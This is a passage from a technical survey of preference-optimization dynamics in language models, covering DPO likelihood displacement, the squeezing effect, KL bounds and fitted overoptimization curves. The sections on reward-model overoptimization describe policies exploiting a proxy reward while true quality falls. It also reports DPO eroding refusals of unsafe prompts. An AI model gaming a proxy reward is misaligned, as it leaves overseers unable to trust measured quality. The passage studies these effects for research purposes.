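At β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55 by the last row, and the policy now almost always gives the opposite of the chosen answer. The divergence would still be 2.71 nats if Yes were the answer the raters wanted.

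Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 (averaged over ten runs), and Yes became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure to Yes, the probability of Sure dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and Maybe, No and Never became more likely. Some of the largest drops were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form.

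IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent displacement. In the toy example, most of the displacement has occurred by the time the margin reaches 3, which is below IPO's target of 5 at β = 0.1.

### Similar representations

A language model computes next-token probabilities from a vector h that represents the text so far, called a hidden embedding, and a vector W_z for each token z, called its unembedding. The log-probability of z is the inner product W_z · h minus a normalizing constant. When DPO trains on a pair of single tokens, the gradient moves h in the direction W_c − W_r, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. A small step therefore changes the log-probability of any token z in proportion to

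W_z · (W_c − W_r) − the average of this quantity over the policy's tokens.

The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembedding vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the difference may point towards tokens that are unrelated or opposite in meaning to the chosen one. In the toy example, No and Never are both negative, and the difference between them points towards Yes. The full analysis by Razin and colleagues also accounts for changes to the unembeddings during training.

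For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖².

The derivation simplifies by treating each hidden embedding as a separate trainable quantity and replacing a set of varying coefficients with 1. To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained on each subset separately. The chosen responses lost more log-probability as the score increased, and gained log-probability on the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the losses.

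Their most serious result is that DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even though the preference data favoured refusals. They sampled two responses from a model to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness over refusal, and the responses came from the model itself, so a mismatch between the data and the reference policy can't explain the result.

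Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rates less. Training only on pairs of compliant answers lowered the refusal rates too, so pairs of refusals are not the only cause.

### The squeezing effect

Probability can also move to a response that the model already favours, whatever its meaning. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token by gradient descent changes the scores by

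−η(1 − π_r) for the rejected token, and +η · π_i for every other token i,

where η is the step size and π_i is the token's current probability. The most probable token gets the largest increase. Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and let η = 1.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
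| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the distribution has a sharp peak. Pushing down A instead makes all three other tokens more probable. This difference may be one reason DPO often works better on responses sampled from the policy, which are rarely so improbable.

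A preference pair also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes cancel on every other token. This is why a policy with a separate score for each response leaves the other scores unchanged. But once the two responses diverge, each later token of the rejected response follows text that the chosen response doesn't contain, so the downward push there has no exact counterpart and can squeeze probability towards the most likely tokens.

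Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these log-probabilities fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen response itself had risen only from −130 to −90.

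The model predicts each most probable token from the chosen response's preceding text, not from the previous most probable tokens, so these tokens together do not form a response the model would write. Their rise in probability shows that the next-token distributions became much more peaked, but not which complete responses became more probable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

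Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, which makes them more probable before DPO starts. The resulting model was slightly worse before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons against a model trained the standard way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images as well as text. It attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that contribute little to the loss but still produce a large, noisy gradient. On this account, the effect comes from leaving that gradient unregulated, not from preference optimization itself.

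### Coupled gradients

Displacement can also be described without reference to the model's internal structure. Let g_c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the weights, and g_r the same for the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, note that DPO moves the weights in the direction g_c − g_r, so a small step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

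chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖².

The chosen response loses probability whenever g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². Suppose the chosen response's gradient has length 1, the rejected response's has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is then 1.6, so the chosen response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, and the margin grows by 1.8. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. They often found that the rejected response's gradient was longer, which makes both responses lose probability. If the chosen response's gradient is longer, both can gain probability, which is a problem when training is meant to stop the model from producing the rejected response.

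The coupling is stronger when the two responses share wording. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. It lost probability when both responses ended in "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the two responses pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, but in nearly the same direction at some of the shared words. When "Negative" is the rejected label, training lowers the probability of "sentiment" after it, and because the two contexts are so similar, this also lowers the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive".

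Yuan and colleagues also prove that the chosen response gains probability when both responses are single tokens, assuming the hidden embeddings stay fixed and only the last layer is trained. The No and Never experiments don't contradict this theorem because they let the hidden embeddings change. The single-token test that Yuan and colleagues ran also differed from those experiments because it used two words with opposite meanings.

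Interference between pairs can add to the effect. Kim and colleagues prove that, if responses don't influence one another, a gradient step makes a response more probable whenever it wins more often in the data than the policy predicts. Under that assumption, a response that wins its only comparison should always become more probable. That happened in their one-pair experiment, but a single step on a large set of pairs made many chosen responses less probable. They attribute the decreases to similarities in meaning between responses.

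### A band for the balance between two pushes

Losses differ in how strongly they push on each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update for any of these losses as d_c · g_c − d_r · g_r, where the loss determines the weights d_c and d_r. Let ρ be the cosine between the two gradients and k the ratio ‖g_r‖/‖g_c‖. If ρ is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise exactly when

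ρ · k ≤ d_c/d_r ≤ k/ρ.

Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain probability above it. In the example with k = 2 and ρ = 0.8, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO and IPO always have a ratio of 1, so they fall below this band. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar and shrinks to a single point when they are parallel.

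For one pair and a very small step of plain gradient descent, the condition follows from the formulas. Whether it also predicts a full training run, with an adaptive optimizer and thousands of interacting pairs, has to be tested. Chen and colleagues do this with plots from Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with up to nine losses. On the Pythia models, DPO and IPO often dropped below the band, and both responses lost probability. Contrastive preference optimization, which adds a term that directly raises the chosen response, often approached or crossed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability. The position relative to the band was also more informative than the type of loss. For example, DDRO, which has separate terms for the two responses, left the band on Pythia-2.8B and did not show the desired behaviour.

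On Mistral-7B, the probabilities of both responses sometimes fell together during contrastive preference optimization, even though the ratio was mostly inside the band. Chen and colleagues reply that the band describes a moment in training and does not guarantee how a run will go. The band also depends on gradients measured during training, so it can help diagnose a run but can't be used to forecast one from β and the data.

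The proposed correction, *reward calibration*, rescales the two pushes so that d_c/d_r equals k, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it multiplies the chosen push by 1.41 and the rejected push by 0.71. The chosen response then gains 0.28 and the rejected one loses 0.57. This protects the chosen response, but the margin grows more slowly, by 0.85 instead of 1.8. In the experiments, calibration kept the ratio inside the band for more of the training, and the chosen response kept its probability more often.

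The largest reported benefits are on Mistral-7B after one pass over the data, where calibration raised DDRO's average benchmark score from 16.5 to 36.3 and DPO's from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain for DPO is doubtful. After two passes, DPO scored 36.8 without calibration and 36.9 with it. The uncalibrated one-pass DPO model was also near chance on multiple-choice science questions (22.7%), yet it solved 37.6% of the grade-school mathematics problems, almost as many as the calibrated model. A fault in the evaluation could produce this strange mix of scores. Calibration gave DPO modest gains on the other models, 1.9 points on Pythia-2.8B and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-7B.

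### A floor under the chosen response

*Bounded DPO* offers a guarantee instead of a rebalanced gradient. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of the policy and the reference:

π_mix(y_r|x) = λ · π_θ(y_r|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_r|x), with λ between 0 and 1.

In ordinary DPO, the loss can approach zero just because the rejected response's probability does. The mixture's probability for any response never falls below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only up to a point.

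The floor follows in two steps. If training starts at the reference and the loss never rises, the ratio π_θ(y_c|x)/π_mix(y_r|x) never drops below its starting value, π_ref(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_r|x). Since π_mix(y_r|x) is at least (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_r|x), it follows that

π_θ(y_c|x) ≥ (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_c|x).

With λ = 0.5, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability. In the toy example, No would stay at 0.425 or above, so Yes could not exceed 0.575. The proof covers a single pair per prompt and assumes the loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the bound is not guaranteed for that pair.

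The floor also doesn't limit the KL divergence. With a single pair, the bounded loss is lowest when the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 1. If that response's reference probability was e^−50, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 50 nats.

Cho and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, and the KL divergence from the reference became large. Bounded DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and it kept the policy close to the reference. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen responses also made them more likely, but it took the policy far from the reference. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, bounded DPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were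 74.3 and 72.7. Each score comes from a single run.

### When both responses should lose probability

These repairs assume that the chosen response should keep its probability, which is not always true. Raters judged it only the better of two, and the model may be able to write something better than either. The optimum of the penalized objective multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z(x), so even a response that won its comparison loses probability if its reward is below β log Z(x).

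Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 0.5 and the rejected one a reward of 0, each with a reference probability of 0.45. A third response, absent from the data, has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.03 and the third a probability of 0.97, which raises the average reward from 0.33 to 0.99. A floor at half the reference probability would rule out this policy, because the chosen response would need a probability of at least 0.225.

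Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that displacement can be part of useful learning. For every response, they divide the target policy's probability by the reference's, then normalize these ratios into a distribution. Training sharpens the policy if this distribution is concentrated on a few responses and smooths it if the distribution is spread over many. Smoothing moves probability from the chosen responses to other acceptable ones. The paper argues that broad goals such as following instructions produce a spread-out distribution. In its experiments, smoothing went with better instruction-following, while sharpening helped with questions that require factual knowledge.

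This smoothing is the opposite of the sharpening that Ren and Sutherland observed, but the chosen response loses probability in both, so its log-probability alone can't distinguish them. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. Refusals are different because a response that is not a refusal is usually harmful.

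### What a KL limit would have ruled out

A tight enough limit on KL divergence would have prevented the loss of refusals. By the formula for two types of response, Llama's fall in refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% requires an average divergence of at least 0.37 nats per response. Gemma's fall from 80.5% to 54.8% requires at least 0.17 nats. But a limit that tight would also have blocked much of the intended improvement. Raising Llama's refusal rate to 100% takes at least 0.30 nats, and a limit that allows this would also allow the rate to fall to 38%.

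A β of 0.1 is far too small to guarantee such a limit. Lowering the bound R²/(8β²) to 0.37 nats would require a β of about 0.58 if R = 1, or 2.7 if raters prefer the best response to the worst by 99 to 1. That bound also applies only at the optimum. If every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant answer, the refusal rate at the optimum cannot be lower than it was at the start of training, whatever β is. The observed fall therefore means that training had not approached the optimum for such a reward, and this cannot be determined from R/β.

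The toy policy that answers Yes 96% of the time satisfies the bound. It is the exact optimum at β = 0.1 for rewards of 0 for Never, 0.3 for No and 0.9 for Yes. These values limit the divergence to 9 nats, and the actual divergence is 2.71 nats. The preference pair fixed only the difference between the rewards for Never and No, and the policy's single weight determined the reward for Yes.

KL is even less informative about a particular chosen response. Removing a response with reference probability q and rescaling the rest gives a KL of −ln(1 − q) nats. For q = e^−50 this is about 2 × 10^−22, so no practical limit on KL would prevent it. The squeezing effect also adds little KL, because it moves probability to tokens that were already likely. Always producing a token with a reference probability of 0.7 adds only 0.36 nats.

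DPO already computes the log-probability of every chosen response during training, so a developer can detect displacement without extra computation. To find out which responses gained probability, the developer has to sample from the policy and read or score the samples.

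## Whether measured KL predicts quality and forgetting

Sampling from a trained policy also yields an estimate of its KL divergence from the reference policy. Researchers use a theorem to calculate from this estimate the most reward that any policy at that divergence can have gained. They also use the estimate to predict how much reward a particular policy did gain, based on curves fitted to experiments.

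### The most that a given KL can buy

The cap follows from a result in the derivation of DPO: no policy's penalized objective exceeds β log Z. That holds for every positive coefficient, whatever method trained the policy, so we can choose the coefficient freely and call it λ. Write K for the policy's KL divergence from the reference and r̄ for the reference's average reward. Then

gain ≤ λK + λ · log E_{π_ref}[ exp( (r − r̄)/λ ) ].

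The last term depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, which means that this term is at most σ²/(2λ) for some σ and every λ. For a normally distributed reward, σ is the standard deviation. The right-hand side is then smallest at λ = σ/√(2K), which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2K).

Doubling the possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence. If rewards span a range R, σ can always be set to R/2, and the limit becomes R · √(K/2). With R = 1, this is the inequality used earlier for scores between 0 and 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, prefers the sub-Gaussian version because most reward models end in a linear layer, so their output is unbounded. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit gains a term proportional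 to K. Kwa and colleagues showed that for truly heavy tails there is no limit.

With normally distributed rewards, the optimum of the penalized objective reaches the cap exactly. Best-of-N sampling comes close. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats and raises the reward by 3.24 standard deviations on average, against a cap of 3.44. Mroueh concludes that a better training algorithm cannot improve on the square-root relationship, because it comes only from how rewards are distributed under the reference policy.

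The same argument applies to −r, so a policy K nats away can also have lost up to σ · √(2K). A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so a policy that starts at 50% can gain at most 50 points. The cap reaches 50 points at 0.5 nats, so beyond that distance it tells us nothing new about the win rate. Song and colleagues' DPO policies were 45 to 69 nats from their references.

### When the preference data set the limit

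A policy can also run out of information about which responses are good. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, put both limits into one formula. In their model there is a large pool of responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool admissible as answers. The developer has M preference pairs and a KL budget of K. Whatever the method,

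gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first half is the cap above. The second half follows because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other responses, so their expected reward stays at the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

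The KL budget is the tighter limit when K is below log(1 + 2pM), and the data are the tighter limit above that.

| Preference pairs | Useful KL, p = 1 (nats) | Largest gain (in σ) | Useful KL, p = 0.001 (nats) | Largest gain (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Once pM is large, ten times as much data raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit, with either error-free labels or Bradley–Terry noise. They recommend increasing the KL budget as log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

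The theorem predicts that quality will plateau but not decline. In the construction that nearly attains the limit, the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward given the data, so increasing KL further improves quality little but does not reduce it on average. Quality falls only if the learned reward is wrong in a way that optimization can exploit.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They used each small model to select among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward reached at any N. For the smallest model with error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, a curve in log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. With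 noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger models with error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than all the alternatives.

The fit supports the shape of the law more than its explanation. The test prompts were new, so hardly any of their responses can have appeared in the training pairs. If rewards were independent, the small reward models would have learned nothing useful about these responses. The models succeeded because real rewards follow patterns that carry over between responses, which the theory represents only through p. The experiments also selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so they don't show that a DPO run with 100,000 pairs stops improving at about 12 nats.

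### Fitted curves for online training

The use of KL as a predictor goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold reward as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased.

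The gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gold gain:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of its peak.

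Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at very small distances because its slope is infinite at d = 0, whereas the square-root cap is a straight line in d. Near the origin, the formula therefore predicts a larger gain than any policy could achieve, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails there.

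The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every proxy and only *b* varied, so one could predict the peak for another proxy size from a few runs. The policy's size mattered less. With the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues found that an explicit KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as ending the run sooner would have, but they caution that this result may be sensitive to other settings. If the result holds, β determines the KL at which a policy stops but doesn't affect how good the policy is at that KL.

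### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but its policies decline in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In runs with a small β, the win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

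Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which has the shape of the best-of-N formula, did about as well. The data support a hump in √KL but can't distinguish between the two formulas. The win rates also scatter considerably. Each comes from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points even if the judge makes no mistakes.

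KL was still far more informative than the statistics that DPO training produces without extra computation. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs showed much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both these statistics and the win rate. The average fall in the chosen responses' log-probability, which takes little computation, did track the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the square root of this fall and found the same hump-shaped curve. The fall approximates the forward KL if supervised training has already taught the reference policy to imitate the chosen responses. The win rate improved at first as those responses lost probability, so moderate likelihood displacement accompanied better summaries.

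Tang and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall with T5 models, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They evaluated policies every 2,000 steps and pooled the results over β and two learning rates. Policies trained with different losses reached similar peaks at similar KL divergences. Points from neighbouring values of β formed a single curve, as expected if β mainly affects how quickly a policy moves along that curve.

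This can be reconciled with IPO's results in the Pythia experiments, where it overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC did. IPO policies also stayed closer to the reference at the same β, so the loss may mostly affect how far a policy moves from the reference, and have less effect on its quality at a given distance.

Model size had a much larger effect on the Pythia curves. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further at the same β, started to decline almost at once and never matched the larger two. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, but they held the proxy reward model fixed. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a smaller policy is also a less accurate reward model. This may be why the curve depends more on policy size in DPO than in their experiments.

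### Equal distances and unequal quality

A curve fitted to one method can predict another method's results badly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and that overoptimization also set in at a much higher KL. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing that doesn't affect the reward, add KL without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behaviour and add little KL.

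Variants of DPO differ too. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO with ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair, and TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. ε-DPO reached a higher peak than DPO and got more performance for its KL than TR-DPO did. In the earlier results, HyPO's policies were better than DPO's and closer to the reference, and of Kruzhilov's two runs with equal loss, the one that had moved less scored 14 points higher. Even so, less KL is better only for policies beyond their peak.

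*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the useful range can be narrow. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two seven-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with the same recipe and chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
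| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

Reducing β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Mistral's score almost unchanged and pushed Tulu's below its starting point. Both models scored highest at a β well below the usual 0.1, although Mistral's score dipped at 0.05. The sweep doesn't include KL measurements, so it doesn't show whether Tulu moved further from its reference model than Mistral did or scored worse at the same distance. For Mistral, Liu and colleagues did find that with a smaller β, more tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's.

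Results on the preference pairs did not reveal Tulu's collapse. At β = 0.005, the collapsed policy's implicit reward ranked 75.0% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 76.6% at the best β. The policy also gave the better response the higher probability in 68% of pairs, up from 44% before training.

### KL on a new task and the loss of old abilities

Preference training can also damage abilities that the preference data don't cover. This damage is hard to measure directly because a language model has so many abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence on prompts from the new task, which is easier to measure, predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere.

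They fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some copies were trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They used six unrelated benchmarks to measure how well the models kept their earlier abilities. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved those abilities much better and changed the policy less. A quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language models.

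Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it further only on whether a digit is odd or even, and measured how well it still recognized clothing. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different policies solve the task perfectly. The table compares how well several quantities predicted forgetting.

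| Measure of change | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 80% |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 34% to 58% |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 52% to 55% |

They also changed the KL deliberately by calculating which perfectly accurate set of labels was closest to the original network's answers. A network given supervised training on those labels forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network reproduced that network's balance of learning and forgetting. So in this setting, the answers the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

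Theory also gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay close to its starting policy when answers are either right or wrong. As β approaches zero, the penalized optimum approaches the nearest policy that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can represent, under conditions that include a convex set of policies. Supervised training can end at any other correct policy, depending on its labels.

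No theorem links the KL on one set of prompts to behaviour on another. A policy could match its reference on every chemistry question and still answer all history questions differently. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain what mechanism produces the relationship and haven't tested it on the largest models. The best predictor they found was the forward KL, whereas the bounds for DPO limit the reverse KL. The two predicted almost equally well on the digit task, which has only ten possible answers, but they can differ enormously on text.

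Only one experiment tested a preference loss, using SimPO on the chemistry questions. The chosen responses came from the supervised data, and the rejected ones were wrong answers from another model. Like supervised fine-tuning, SimPO produced more KL and more forgetting at a given accuracy than the two online methods. Its loss has no reference policy, and this version also didn't divide by response length. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test DPO or IPO, so it is unknown whether policies trained with those losses would lie on the same forgetting curve.

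### A late drop at a fixed β

Yamamoto and Kawahara, who expect the bound R/β to protect newly learned facts, do test DPO. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 stories and articles. The model then correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about them without seeing the text. They then did preference training on 52,582 pairs, each with a correct answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

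About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. Ordinary DPO makes these correct answers less probable. The proposed method, style-debiased DPO, uses another model to find these pairs and trains on them in reverse, with a weight that cancels the average effect of style at the start of training. The table shows accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, all with β = 0.1.

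| Learning rate | DPO, best | DPO, final | Style-debiased, best | Style-debiased, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% |

For a given reward range, R/β is the same in every row, yet the late drop varies from 0.3 to 6 points. The drop depends mainly on the learning rate, which isn't in the bound. Yamamoto and Kawahara's explanation, overshooting, is plausible, but they report no KL measurements to confirm it. Broken formatting also caused part of DPO's decline. In some runs, only 59% to 84% of its outputs contained a readable answer, so the model may still have stored facts that it could no longer state properly.

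Even if training reached the optimum, the bound would guarantee little about forgetting here. Their argument limits the change in stored knowledge to a constant times √(KL/2). If that constant is 1, guaranteeing a change of at most five percentage points requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats. With R = 1, the sharper bound R²/(8β²) ensures this only if β is at least 5, which is 50 times the value they used.

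General abilities declined little during style-debiased DPO. The average score on six standard benchmarks fell by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.3 during the training on synthetic text. Yamamoto and Kawahara see this as consistent with their argument, but not as proof. Half of the preference data was general-purpose pairs added to prevent forgetting, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those pairs from the effect of staying near the reference.

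### The cost of borrowing a curve

KL predicts quality well when the model, data and training method stay the same. A developer can then measure the KL divergence and win rate of several checkpoints, fit the hump-shaped curve of win rate against KL, and stop training near its peak. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that checkpoints from different values of β can share one curve, so the developer may not need a separate sweep for each β.

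Using someone else's curve is much riskier, because where the curve peaks is very sensitive to the fitted constants. In the formula for reinforcement learning with a = 1, the gain peaks at 55 nats if b is 1/3. If b is 1/2, it peaks at 7.4 nats and is back to zero at 55. A developer who stopped at the first curve's peak would lose the entire improvement if their policy followed the second curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the size of the reward model was enough to change b.
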